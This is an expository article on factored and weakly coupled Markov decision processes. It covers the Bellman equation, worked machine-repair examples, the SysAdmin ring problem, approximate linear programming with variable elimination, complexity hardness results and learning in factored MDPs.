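# Factored and weakly coupled Markov decision processes for planning with many agents

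## What it means for the parts of a decision problem to be coupled

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a mathematical model of repeated decisions in a system that changes partly by chance. At each step, a decision maker sees the state of the system, chooses an action and collects a reward. The state and action determine how likely each next state is. Researchers in operations research, control theory and artificial intelligence use MDPs for problems like maintaining machines, allocating health-care resources and directing robots.

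Markov decision processes (MDPs) are hard to apply to systems with many components. If each component has its own local state and actions, a state of the whole system is a list of all the local states, and the number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of components. Two families of models avoid this growth by assuming structure. In a factored MDP, each part of the state depends on only a few other parts from one step to the next. In a weakly coupled MDP, each component evolves by itself, and only a shared limit on actions, such as a budget, links the components. The choice between them depends on how the components affect one another.

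### States, policies and values

In *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2003) define an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward function $R(x,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $x$, and a transition model $P(x' \mid x,a)$ for the probability of moving from $x$ to $x'$. The Markov assumption is that once the present state is known, the past does not help predict the next state. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) point out in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* that this is a property of the model, not of the system. If the last few steps matter, the modeller can include them in the state, which increases the number of states.

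A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action to every state. To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards, and the usual choice is a discounted sum. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, makes a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now count $\gamma^t$ times its size, which also keeps an infinite sum finite. The value function of a policy gives the expected discounted sum from each starting state:

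$$V_\pi(x) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(x_t, \pi(x_t)) \,\Big|\, x_0 = x\Big].$$

The optimal value function $V^*$ gives the best value that any policy can reach from each state. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(x) = \max_a \Big[ R(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\, V^*(x') \Big].$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, under the best action. A policy that takes a best action in every state is optimal.

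A single machine shows the equation at work. While working, the machine earns 1 per step and has a 0.9 chance of still working at the next step. While down, it earns nothing, and its operator can either leave it or pay 0.4 for a repair that is certain to have it working at the next step. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and write $U$ for the value of a working machine and $D$ for the value of one that is down. Then

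$$U = 1 + 0.9\,(0.9\,U + 0.1\,D), \qquad D = \max\{\,0.9\,D,\; -0.4 + 0.9\,U\,\}.$$

If repair is the better choice, these equations give $U \approx 8.84$ and $D \approx 7.56$. Waiting one step before repairing the machine would be worth $0.9 \times 7.56 \approx 6.80$, so repairing it immediately is better.

### How joint states and actions multiply

The standard exact methods (value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming) all use a value for every state, so their running time grows at least as fast as the number of states. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks give the example of an office robot that fetches mail and coffee and tidies a laboratory. Its world has six features. The robot's location and the tidiness of the laboratory have five values each, and the other four are yes-or-no facts, such as whether the robot is carrying coffee. This gives $5 \times 5 \times 2^4 = 400$ states, and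 every further yes-or-no feature doubles the number.

When each component has its own actions, the number of possible action combinations multiplies as well. Suppose there are ten machines, each either working or down, and each can be repaired or left alone. A joint state lists the local state of every machine, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ joint states. A joint action lists the local action for every machine, so there are also 1,024 joint actions. Together they form about a million state-action pairs. A full transition table gives the probability of each next joint state for each pair, so it has about 1.07 billion entries. Twenty machines have about 1.1 trillion state-action pairs, and a hundred machines have more than $10^{30}$ joint states.

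Learning from experience does not avoid this problem. Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning (learning to act by trial and error), stores one number for each pair of state and action. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019) point out in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* that with many agents this table is exponentially large too. They also cite complexity results showing that such problems remain intractable in general even when they have structure. So either the assumption about how the parts interact has to be strong enough to rule out the hard cases, or the method has to accept an approximate answer.

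### Four questions to ask of any model

Much of the difference between one model and another comes down to four questions:

1. What does each component's next state depend on?
2. How does the reward split into terms?
3. Is there one global action, a single choice that may affect every component, or a local action for each component?
4. Which joint actions are allowed?

It helps to begin with the answers that make a problem easy. Suppose that each component's next state depends only on its own state and its own action, a property with the name transition independence. Suppose also that the reward is additive, meaning a sum of terms that each depend on one component, that every component has a local action, and that every combination of local actions is allowed. Now try a value function of the form $V(x) = \sum_i V_i(x_i)$ in the Bellman equation. Its right-hand side becomes

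$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_n} \sum_i \Big[ r_i(x_i,a_i) + \gamma \sum_{x_i'} P_i(x_i' \mid x_i,a_i)\, V_i(x_i') \Big] = \sum_i \max_{a_i} \Big[ r_i(x_i,a_i) + \gamma \sum_{x_i'} P_i(x_i' \mid x_i,a_i)\, V_i(x_i') \Big].$$

The right-hand side splits into $n$ separate Bellman equations for two reasons. First, the expected next value of component $i$ involves only that component's own transition probabilities, since the probabilities of the others add up to 1 and drop out. Second, the maximum of the sum equals the sum of the maxima, since each $a_i$ appears in only one term and can be chosen freely. Ten machines are therefore ten problems with two states each, and two working machines of the kind above are together worth $2 \times 8.84$, or about 17.7.

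Every kind of coupling breaks this argument, but not all at the same step. If a neighbour affects a component's transitions, the component's expected next value depends on the neighbour's state. With a joint reward, which depends on several components and cannot be divided among them, the expression inside the brackets is no longer a sum of separate terms for each component. A limit on joint actions does not change the expression inside the brackets, but it prevents exchanging the maximum and the sum. A global action also prevents this exchange, because the same choice appears in every term.

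### The factored MDP

In a factored MDP the state is a list of variables $x = (x_1,\dots,x_n)$, and

$$P(x' \mid x,a) = \prod_i P_i\big(x_i' \mid x[\mathrm{Pa}_i],\, a\big), \qquad R(x,a) = \sum_j r_j\big(x[C_j],\, a\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{Pa}_i$, the parents of variable $i$, is the small set of variables that directly influence its next value, and $x[\mathrm{Pa}_i]$ contains their values in state $x$. The scope $C_j$ is the set of variables on which the reward term $r_j$ depends. Guestrin and colleagues use a factory as an example. In any one step, the quality of a cell's parts depends directly only on the cell itself and on what it receives from its neighbours, although in the long run a faulty cell early in the production line can damage everything after it.

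In the formula, $a$ can be one global action, with a separate set of parents and probabilities for each choice, or a list $(a_1,\dots,a_g)$ of the local actions of $g$ agents. *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and Parr, 2001) uses the list and lets action variables be parents alongside state variables, so that each next value depends on a few states and a few actions. If the next state of each of ten machines depends on its own current state, one neighbour's state and its own action, eight probabilities describe each machine and 80 describe the system, compared with about 1.07 billion entries in the full table.

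### The weakly coupled MDP

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving an O(1/N) Optimality Gap in Average-Reward Weakly-Coupled MDPs*, give a current definition of a weakly coupled MDP. It consists of $N$ small MDPs, which they call arms. Given the current states and actions, the arms move independently, their rewards add up, and $K$ budgets limit what they may do at the same time. Their arms are identical. *Lyapunov-Based Sample Complexity Analysis for Weakly-Coupled MDPs* (2026) has the same model with arms that may differ:

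$$P(s' \mid s,a) = P_1(s_1' \mid s_1,a_1) \times \dots \times P_N(s_N' \mid s_N,a_N),$$

$$R(s,a) = r_1(s_1,a_1) + \dots + r_N(s_N,a_N),$$

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_{k,i}(s_i,a_i) \le \alpha_k N \quad \text{for } k = 1,\dots,K.$$

The number $c_{k,i}(s_i,a_i)$ is the amount of resource $k$ that arm $i$ uses, and $\alpha_k N$ is the budget for that resource at each step. Action 0 uses no resources, so choosing it for every arm is always feasible. The inequality is a linking constraint, and it is the only coupling between the arms. With two actions per arm, active and passive, and a single budget on the number of active arms, the model becomes a restless bandit, which has a large literature of its own.

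A budget rules out some joint actions, but usually leaves too many to list. With ten technicians and a hundred machines, for example, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose which ten machines to visit.

| | Factored MDP | Weakly coupled MDP |
|---|---|---|
| A component's next state depends on | a few variables and the action | its own state and its own action |
| The reward is a sum of terms | each with a small scope | each for one component |
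| Actions | one global action, or a list of local actions | one local action per component |
| Allowed joint actions | usually all | those within the shared budgets |

The two definitions overlap. The transition formula of the weakly coupled model is the factored formula with the smallest possible sets of parents, and some authors treat one as a special case of the other. In *Piecewise Linear Value Function Approximation for Factored MDPs*, Poupart, Boutilier and colleagues (2002) call a factored MDP weakly coupled if only a small set of variables is relevant to each reward term. They find this set by starting with the variables in the term and repeatedly adding the parents, under every action, of the variables already in the set. Their definition lets subtasks share some variables, such as the condition of equipment they all use, and lets limits on the feasible joint actions link the subtasks.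 If ten machines form a ring in which each affects the next, this search collects all ten for every reward term, so the ring is not weakly coupled by this definition even though it has a short factored description.

*Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also uses a shared core, but is closer to the budget definition. The state of one "major" process, a platform, sets the budgets for many "minor" processes, its participants.

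### Two machines, three couplings

Two machines are enough to show each coupling separately. Each version below has only one of the three couplings. If a function of two binary variables is a sum of two separate functions, $f(x_1,x_2) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2)$, then $f(1,1) + f(0,0)$ must equal $f(1,0) + f(0,1)$. When these two sums differ, the function cannot be split this way.

In **version A**, the transitions are coupled. A working machine earns 1 per step. It survives to the next step with probability 0.9 if its neighbour is working now and 0.5 if not. There are no repairs, and for simplicity we count only two steps, without discounting. A working machine is then worth $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$ beside a working neighbour and $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$ beside a broken one. Although the reward is additive, a machine's value depends on its neighbour's state as well as its own. The pair is worth 3.8 if both work,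 1.5 if one does and 0 if neither does, so the additivity check fails because $3.8 + 0 \neq 1.5 + 1.5$.

Ignoring this dependence can lead to bad decisions. Suppose that, over three steps, machine 1 starts out working and machine 2 starts out down, and the operator can order a repair now that will have machine 2 working at the second step. Machine 2 would then earn 1 at the second step. Machine 1 has an even chance of still working at that step, so machine 2 would still be working at the third with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.7$, which brings its expected earnings to 1.7. The repair also raises machine 1's value from $1 + 0.5 \times 1.5 = 1.75$ to $1 + 0.5 \times 1.9 = 1.95$, because machine 1 is more likely to keep working after the second step if machine 2 is working then. The repair therefore adds $1.7 + 0.2 = 1.9$ in total. It is worth making at a cost of 1.8, but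 an operator who counted only machine 2's earnings would refuse it.

The dependence spreads over longer horizons. In a long row where each machine affects the next, a machine's two-step value depends on the machine before it, its three-step value also depends on the one before that, and its long-run value depends on every machine upstream. A short description of a factored MDP therefore does not guarantee a short solution. Guestrin and colleagues state in the 2003 paper that exact solution may remain intractable even when the description is compact, and they instead use approximate value functions built from functions that each depend on only a few variables.

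In **version B**, the machines do not affect each other, but they share one technician, who can make only one repair. Both machines are down, and each repair earns 1 at the next step. In the notation above, $a_i$ is 1 for a repair and 0 otherwise, and the linking constraint is $a_1 + a_2 \le 1$. Solved alone, each machine has an optimum of 1, for a total of 2, but the technician can earn only 1. The best gain is 1 if both machines are down, 1 if one is down and 0 if neither is. The check would require $1 + 0 = 1 + 1$, so it fails again, this time because the joint optimum is less than the sum of the separate optima.

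The separate solutions are still useful. Dropping the limit on the technician's time only adds options, so the sum of their values is an upper bound on what is achievable. They also rank the machines. If one repair earned 3 and the other 1, the technician would go to the machine whose repair earned 3. A penalty on using the technician's time can also replace the limit, which lets each machine be solved alone.

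**Version C** has a joint reward. Both machines are down again, but this time there are enough technicians to repair both. Each repair costs 0.4, and the pair earns 1 at the next step only if both machines work.

| | Leave machine 2 | Repair machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave machine 1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Repair machine 1 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

Repairing both machines yields $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$, the best outcome, but repairing only one yields $-0.4$, which is worse than the 0 from repairing neither. If two operators both start from "leave" and each considers changing only their own choice, neither will switch. The check compares $0.2 + 0$, the total for repairing both and repairing neither, with $-0.4 - 0.4$, the total for repairing each machine alone. The difference is 1, the reward that the machines earn together.

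Splitting the joint reward between the machines does not solve this problem. If each machine receives half, a repair yields $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$ for its machine when the other operator also repairs, and $-0.4$ otherwise, so the right choice for one machine still depends on the choice for the other. The operators need to coordinate, and a price on repairs would not help them as it does in version B, because no resource is scarce.

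### A dispute over words

The literature on networked learning contains descriptions that don't match these definitions. It studies many agents on a network who learn by trial and error, where each agent's next state depends on its neighbours' states. Its papers usually treat their own model as distinct from both factored and weakly coupled MDPs.

Agents in a factored MDP can have their own actions. In their 2001 multi-agent paper, Guestrin and colleagues wrote that "we factor not only the states but also the actions", because their earlier algorithms could handle exponentially many states but went through the actions one by one, which is impractical when every agent has its own. Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward*, distinguish their networked model from factored MDPs, in which they write that "there is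 a global action affecting every agent". Qu, Wierman and Li had made the same distinction a year earlier, adding that the agents in a factored MDP have no actions of their own. This description is wrong for factored MDPs in general, but it fits the main example in one of the works they cite, a 2003 paper by Guestrin and colleagues, where a single administrator looks after a network of $m$ computers and has $m+1$ choices, to reboot one of them or to do nothing. In the networked papers, an agent's next state depends on its neighbours' states and its own action, and this transition formula is a special case of the 2001 formula. The networked model differs in other ways, such as requiring each agent to act on its own local state alone.

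The confusion over weakly coupled MDPs is more serious. In both papers, Qu and colleagues say only that the agents' transitions are decoupled, which is correct but doesn't specify what couples the agents. In the first version of *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (MARL stands for multi-agent reinforcement learning), Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2026) added that "coupling only occurs through the reward". They cite *Solving Very Large Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, in which Meuleau, Hauskrecht and colleagues (1998) assume the opposite. Meuleau and colleagues study how to allocate resources to up to thousands of tasks. The utilities of the tasks are independent, resources given to one task do not influence the status of any other, and the MDPs are "weakly coupled by resource constraints". This is version B, whereas the description by Chakraborty and colleagues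 fits version C.

Researchers do study problems like version C, but calling them weakly coupled in Meuleau's sense may lead readers to use methods that rely on an additive reward. The resource sense is also the one in current use. Hong and colleagues used this definition in September 2026, and *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement* (2025) presents weakly coupled MDPs as a class of multi-agent models that includes restless bandits as a special case.

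A third use of the phrase describes regions of a single state space rather than components that exist side by side. Parr (1998), in *Flexible Decomposition Algorithms for Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Problems*, calls an MDP weakly coupled if its state space divides into regions that only a few states connect. Parr's example is the trip home from work, where an office has one door onto a corridor, the corridor leads to a few exits, and each street meets others at a few points. One can compute a small set of policies for each region and then solve a much smaller problem to choose which policy to adopt on entering each region. In Parr's illustration with four rooms, that smaller problem has eight states. Because the decision maker is in one region at a time, the total number of states is the sum of the region sizes, whereas for components it is the product of their sizes. Four rooms with 25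 positions each make 100 states, while four machines with 25 local states each make 390,625.

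## One administrator for a network of computers: local states and a global action

In the SysAdmin problem, the running example of Guestrin and colleagues, a single administrator can reboot one of $m$ computers at each step or do nothing. Each machine is either working or down, and each working machine earns money at every step. Machines fail at random and are much more likely to fail if a neighbour is down.

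Each machine has a local state and the reward is additive, but the action is global, so rebooting machine 3 rules out rebooting machine 7 in the same step. Failures also spread between machines, so the value of a repair includes its effect on the machines downstream. Without that spread, the limit of one repair per step would be the only coupling, and the problem would be a restless bandit.

### The network as a diagram

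In a one-way ring of ten machines, machine 1 affects machine 2, machine 2 affects machine 3, and so on until machine 10 affects machine 1. A dynamic Bayesian network is a diagram of how such a system changes in one step. It has a node on the left for each machine's current state and a node on the right for each machine's next state. Arrows run from left to right and show direct influence. In this ring, each node on the right has two incoming arrows, one from the same machine and one from the machine before it. No arrows connect the nodes on the right, so the machines' next states are independent given all the machines' current states.

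Each node on the right also has a small table of probabilities. In a worked example, Guestrin and colleagues use these chances that a machine will be working at the next step:

| Machine now | Machine before it | Left alone | After a reboot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Working | 0.9 | 1 |
| Working | Down | 0.5 | 1 |
| Down | Working | 0.09 | 1 |
| Down | Down | 0.05 | 1 |

For each action, a machine's table has four rows with one probability each, so ten machines require 40 probabilities. A full transition table for the same action has a row and a column for each of the 1,024 joint states, or 1,048,576 entries. For all eleven actions, the totals are 440 probabilities and about 11.5 million entries. Rebooting a machine changes only that machine's table, so the 440 probabilities can be reduced to 80. Each machine requires only two columns of four probabilities, one column for when it is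 rebooted and one for when it is not.

The saving depends on the number of arrows into each node. If every machine affects one central server, the server's table needs a row for every combination of the other machines' states, so its size doubles with each machine added.

### Why the value function is larger than the model

As in the long row of machines described earlier, the value of a machine on the ring gradually comes to depend on more of the machines upstream of it. If the administrator never reboots anything, each application of the Bellman equation, called a backup, adds one machine to the scope of every term in the value. With three steps left, for example, machine 3's term depends on machines 1, 2 and 3. Machine 3 has a 0.783 chance of working two steps from now if all three are working now, but a 0.637 chance if machine 1 is down and the other two are working.

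After $k$ backups, a term can depend on $k$ machines, so a table for it has $2^k$ entries. After ten backups, each term depends on the whole ring. The effect of a distant machine weakens in this example but does not disappear.

Choosing which machine to reboot widens the scope even faster. Let $x_i$ be 1 if machine $i$ is working and 0 if not, and let $g_i(x_{i-1},x_i)$ be the chance in the "left alone" column. With two steps left, the optimal value is

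$$V_2(x) = \sum_i x_i + \gamma\Big[\sum_i g_i(x_{i-1},x_i) + \max_i\big(1 - g_i(x_{i-1},x_i)\big)\Big].$$

The last term is the gain from the best reboot. Finding it requires comparing all ten machines, so the term's scope is the whole ring after only two backups. The comparison is harder over a long horizon, because repairing one broken machine delays the repair of another and puts the second machine's successors at risk. Guestrin and colleagues note that the optimal choice on a ring may depend on the status of every machine.

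A function with a wide scope can still have a short description. The formula for $V_2$, for example, involves all ten machines and fits on one line. It is harder to determine whether every factored MDP has a short formula for a good policy, even if nobody knows how to find it.

### The worst cases

Finding the formula is hard in general. Standard methods find an optimal policy for an MDP written out as a full table in time polynomial in the size of the table. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) shows that if the MDP is written as a dynamic Bayesian network, even finding an approximately optimal policy is EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so the result does not depend on a conjecture such as P ≠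 NP. It concerns the worst case, and Lusena and colleagues stress that a fast algorithm may still come close to the optimum on many instances.

Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, some factored MDPs have no good policy that can be written down compactly. Allender, Arora and colleagues showed this in 2002 in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*. They constructed a family of factored MDPs in which no Boolean circuit of polynomial size computes a good policy. Such circuits can compute all the standard kinds of formula used in AI and statistics, so the obstacle is the size of the policy as well as the search for it. By contrast, colouring a network with three colours so that no neighbours match may take a long search, but the answer is just a list of colours. The MDPs in the family are simple in structure, with a bounded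 number of parents for each variable, two actions, and a reward that depends on a single variable.

The proof turns an Arthur–Merlin game, a conversation between two players, into an MDP. Merlin has unlimited computing power and tries to convince Arthur that the answer to a question is yes. Arthur has only polynomial time and flips a coin to generate random challenges. Merlin can always get Arthur to accept if the answer is yes, but if it is no, Arthur will very probably reject whatever Merlin does. Earlier work had shown that every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, has such a game.

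Allender and colleagues make each bit of Arthur's memory a state variable. Arthur computes in small local steps, so each bit's next value depends on only a few others, as a factored MDP requires. The decision maker plays Merlin, choosing each bit to send, and earns a reward only if Arthur accepts. The best expected reward equals the probability that Arthur accepts when Merlin plays perfectly.

Suppose a small circuit could play Merlin well. A slightly larger circuit could then play both sides, run the game many times and answer yes if any run ended in acceptance. This would solve the original PSPACE problem, so small circuits could solve everything in PSPACE, which most complexity theorists believe is false. The argument still works if the policy earns only a polynomially small fraction of the best reward, because more runs make up for the lower chance of acceptance. Under a stronger assumption,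 small circuits cannot achieve even an exponentially small fraction.

Liberatore (2002), in *The Size of MDP Factored Policies*, independently proved that some optimal policies need exponential space even in factored form. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, later studied the Q-function, which gives the value of each action in each state. They describe a broad class of MDPs whose transitions and rewards have constant-depth circuits of polynomial size, but whose optimal Q-function needs constant-depth circuits of exponential size. Constant-depth circuits are much weaker than the circuits Allender and colleagues allow, so this result rules out less for any one MDP.

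None of this shows that planning for a ring of failing computers is hard. The variables in the Allender construction simulate an arbitrary computation, while machines that only make their neighbours fail may have much simpler good policies. For a network with a central server and a ring of clients, Guestrin and colleagues' approximate method produced a simple policy of fixing the server if it is faulty and otherwise fixing any other faulty machine.

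### A value function made of small pieces

The approximate method starts by restricting the form of the answer. It looks for a value function

$$\hat V(x) = \sum_j w_j\, h_j(x[C_j]),$$

where each basis function $h_j$ depends on a small set of variables $C_j$. The modeller chooses the basis functions, and the algorithm chooses the weights $w_j$. On the ring, a simple choice is a constant $h_0 = 1$ and one function $h_i = x_i$ for each machine. This leaves eleven weights to find, where an exact value function has 1,024 values. The weight $w_i$ is an estimate of how much more the network is worth with machine $i$ working than with it down.

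Koller and Parr (1999), in *Computing Factored Value Functions for Policies in Structured MDPs*, used this form to stop scopes from growing with each step. Their algorithm projects the result of each dynamic programming step back onto an additive function, so scopes can widen for only one step at a time.

That one step is cheap. The expected next value of $\hat V$ is the weighted sum of the expected next values of its basis functions, and each of these, called a backprojection, is

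$$g_j^a(x) = \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\, h_j(x'[C_j]).$$

The sum runs over all 1,024 next states, but the probabilities of the variables outside $C_j$ sum to 1, as they did for fully separate components. This leaves a sum over the next values of the variables in $C_j$, whose probabilities depend only on their parents. For $h_i = x_i$, the backprojection is the chance that machine $i$ works at the next step, which is the four-row table given earlier.

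The weights come from a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. An MDP has an exact version, with one unknown $V(x)$ for each state:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_x \alpha(x) V(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(x) \ge R(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\, V(x') \ \text{ for all } x, a.$$

The weights $\alpha(x)$ are positive and sum to 1. Any $V$ that satisfies the constraints is at least as large as $V^*$ in every state, and $V^*$ also satisfies them, so $V^*$ minimizes the objective for any such $\alpha$.

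Putting $\hat V$ in place of $V$ gives the approximate linear program. Its unknowns are the weights $w_j$, and its constraints become

$$\sum_j w_j h_j(x) \ge R(x,a) + \gamma \sum_j w_j\, g_j^a(x) \quad \text{for all } x, a.$$

The objective is easy to compute. If $\alpha$ gives every state the same weight, each machine is working in half the states, and the objective is $w_0 + \tfrac12\sum_i w_i$. A solution still lies above $V^*$ everywhere, so minimising the objective also minimises the average overestimate. Unlike in the exact program, $\alpha$ affects the answer, because the restricted form may have to fit some states less closely to fit others better.

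The ring is simple enough to solve by hand. Let each machine earn 1 and let $\gamma = 0.9$. Since all machines are alike, there is an optimal solution in which they share one weight $w$. Two kinds of constraint turn out to be tight. If every machine is down and the administrator reboots one, the constraint is $0.1\,w_0 \ge 1.305\,w$. If one machine is down and the administrator reboots it, the constraint is $0.1\,w_0 \ge 9 - 1.17\,w$. With equality in both,

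$$\hat V(x) \approx 47.45 + 3.64 \times (\text{number of machines working}).$$

All the other constraints also hold, but confirming this requires checking them, and there is one constraint for each state and action.

### Replacing the constraints

With $m$ machines there are $(m+1)\,2^m$ constraints, or 11,264 for ten machines and about 142 billion for 32. One approach keeps only a random sample of them. Guestrin (2003) points out in *Planning Under Uncertainty in Complex Structured Environments* that the guarantees for this approach require sampling from a particular distribution that is often unattainable. The factored linear program of Guestrin and colleagues enforces every constraint without listing them all.

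The first step is to combine all the constraints for one action into a single condition. They hold in every state exactly when they hold in the worst one:

$$0 \ge \max_x \Big\{ R(x,a) + \sum_j w_j\big[\gamma\, g_j^a(x) - h_j(x)\big] \Big\}.$$

Everything inside the braces has a small scope. On the ring, apart from a constant, it is a sum of terms $f_i(x_{i-1},x_i)$ that each involve two neighbouring machines. Variable elimination finds the maximum of such a sum by removing one variable at a time. Machine 10 appears in only two terms, $f_{10}$ and $f_1$, so one can maximise over its state first and store the result:

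$$e(x_9,x_1) = \max_{x_{10}} \big[ f_{10}(x_9,x_{10}) + f_1(x_{10},x_1) \big].$$

This is a table with four entries. The remaining problem is a ring of nine machines, with $e$ in place of the two terms. Repeating the step removes machine 9, then machine 8, and so on, and no table has more than four entries.

So far this works only if the weights are known, whereas here the program has to find them. Guestrin and colleagues therefore turn each entry of $e$ into a new unknown, $u(x_9,x_1)$, and require

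$$u(x_9,x_1) \ge f_{10}(x_9,x_{10}) + f_1(x_{10},x_1) \quad \text{for } x_{10} = 0 \text{ and } x_{10} = 1.$$

The $f$ terms are linear in the weights, so these eight inequalities are linear too. Each later elimination adds new unknowns and inequalities, and the last inequality requires the final total to be at most zero.

The new program allows exactly the same weights as the old one. If the inequalities hold, each $u$ is at least as large as the maximum it stands for, so the true maximum is at most zero. Conversely, if the true maximum is at most zero, setting each $u$ equal to its maximum satisfies all the inequalities. The method's only approximation is therefore the choice of basis functions.

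| Machines on the ring | One constraint per state and action | Inequalities after elimination |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 115 |
| 10 | 11,264 | 781 |
| 32 | about 142 billion | 8,151 |

With four machines, the new program is larger than the original, and it also has extra unknowns and equations that define them. But its size grows with the square of the number of machines, while the original's grows exponentially.

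The ring is an easy case because eliminating a machine links only its two neighbours. In a denser network, elimination can link many variables, and the new table needs an entry for every combination of their values. The time and memory required grow exponentially with the induced width, which is the largest number of variables that a new table has to cover. The width depends on the elimination order. Finding the best order is NP-hard, and for some networks even the best order gives a large width.

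Guestrin and colleagues tested a network in which all machines can affect a central server, and each machine receives a message from one randomly chosen neighbour at each step. Because the server can receive a message from any machine, an ordinary table for its next state must cover all of them, and the running time grew exponentially. But once the sender is known, the server's next state does not depend on the other machines. Storing the probabilities as rules of the form "if the sender is machine 4 and machine 4 is dead, then …" made the running time polynomial. On the simpler star network, where the server affects the clients, tables were faster because handling rules adds overhead.

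The program also has a separate set of constraints for each action, which is manageable for one administrator but not for a team with an agent at every machine.

### How good the resulting policies are

The administrator looks one step ahead and picks the reboot with the highest expected value under $\hat V$. In the example solved by hand, all machines have the same weight, so the best reboot is the one that most increases a machine's chance of working at the next step.

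This can be short-sighted. Suppose machines 4 and 5 are both down and machine 3 keeps working. A reboot raises machine 5's chance of working by 0.95 and machine 4's by 0.91, so the administrator reboots machine 5. But machine 5 then sits behind a machine that is probably still down. The expected number of working machines among these two, added over the next two steps, is 2.63 if the administrator starts with machine 5 and 2.95 if the administrator starts with machine 4, assuming the better reboot of the pair at the second step. Single-machine functions cannot express that a working machine is worth more when the one before it is also working, so capturing this takes functions of neighbouring pairs, which make the linear program larger.

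No guarantee made in advance covers every choice of basis functions. A bound is available afterwards. The Bellman error of $\hat V$ is the largest difference, over all states, between the two sides of the Bellman equation when $\hat V$ takes the place of $V^*$. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy that looks one step ahead with $\hat V$, then in every state

$$V^*(x) - V_{\hat\pi}(x) \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma} \times \text{Bellman error}.$$

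Variable elimination can compute this Bellman error without visiting every state, provided each action affects only a few variables. The bound may still be too loose to be useful. In the ring example, the Bellman error is about 5.29, which occurs at a state where working and broken machines alternate. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the multiplier is 18, so the bound on the loss is about 95, close to the limit of 100 on any policy's total reward.

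Approximate policy iteration targets this bound more directly. It starts with a policy and chooses weights that minimize the largest error in that policy's value equation. It then switches to the policy found by looking one step ahead with the new weights, and repeats. If the process settles on a policy, that policy's loss is at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the remaining error. The process did settle in all of Guestrin and colleagues' experiments.

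The algorithm must represent each policy it considers as a list of local situations, sorted by the benefit of acting on them. This works only under an extra assumption, that each action affects few variables. On the ring, the benefit of rebooting a machine depends only on that machine and the one before it, so ten machines give at most 40 entries plus "do nothing". The algorithm also needs more computation, because each round solves a linear program with two sets of constraints for every entry in the list, while the approximate linear program is solved only once.

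In their 2001 multi-agent paper, Guestrin and colleagues compared the two methods on one-way rings of up to 32 machines, which have over 4 billion states. Linear programming was much faster. When both methods used single-machine functions, policy iteration found slightly better policies at some sizes. Linear programming with functions of three consecutive machines found much better policies, and still took less time than policy iteration with single-machine functions. On this problem, extra computing time improved policies more when spent on richer basis functions than on policy iteration, the method with the stronger guarantee.

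Results could be compared with the true optimum only on small networks of up to ten machines. On these, the policies were closer to optimal than the value functions behind them, because an inexact value function can still lead to good decisions if it ranks the actions correctly. In a star with one server and up to six clients, policy iteration produced a value function that was off by 12 percent, but the policy was optimal. On a one-way ring of eight machines, policy iteration with functions of neighbouring pairs produced a value function that was off by about 10 percent and a policy that lost 6 percent.

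A more extreme example is an artificial problem with $n$ yes-or-no variables, where the only reward comes when all the variables are true. The best way to reach that state is to step through all $2^n$ combinations in binary order. Because of discounting, each combination has a different value. A decision diagram, which stores a function by branching on one variable after another, therefore needs exponentially many endpoints to represent the optimal value function. The factored linear program found an optimal policy in polynomial time with $n+1$ basis functions.

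### Learning the probabilities

So far the administrator has known the probabilities in the table. If they are unknown, a factored model greatly reduces how much the administrator has to learn.

Suppose the administrator knows the shape of the ring and knows that reboots work, but has to estimate the 40 probabilities for machines left alone. With 625 observations of a situation, the standard error of its estimated probability is at most 0.02, so the 40 situations require 25,000 observations in total. If one of the ten machines is rebooted at each step, the other nine each provide an observation, and about 2,800 steps would be enough provided the situations came up equally often. A learner that treats every joint state as unrelated to the others has 11,264 state-action pairs. Visiting each pair 625 times would take about 7 million steps, and 625 visits are too few to estimate a distribution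 over 1,024 next states well.

Some situations are rare in practice, so a learner has to seek them out. The factored model also helps with this. To learn what happens to a particular working machine when it is behind a broken one, the administrator only needs to see that pair in those states, whatever the other eight machines are doing.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Kearns and Koller, 1999) presents an algorithm that guarantees this saving. The algorithm extends one by Kearns and Singh for ordinary MDPs, and its running time is polynomial in the number of parameters of the dynamic Bayesian network, which may be exponentially smaller than the number of joint states. It must be given the arrows of the network, though not the probabilities, and an algorithm for approximate planning.

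The second requirement is hard to meet because, given the hardness results above, no efficient planner works for every factored MDP. *Optimistic Initialization and Greediness Lead to Polynomial Time Learning in Factored MDPs* (2009) points out that factored versions of other well-known learning algorithms also require a planner. If the planner uses basis functions, the best provable result is a bounded distance from the optimum, and the bound depends on how good those functions are. The factored structure therefore reduces the experience a learner needs much more reliably than it reduces the computation.

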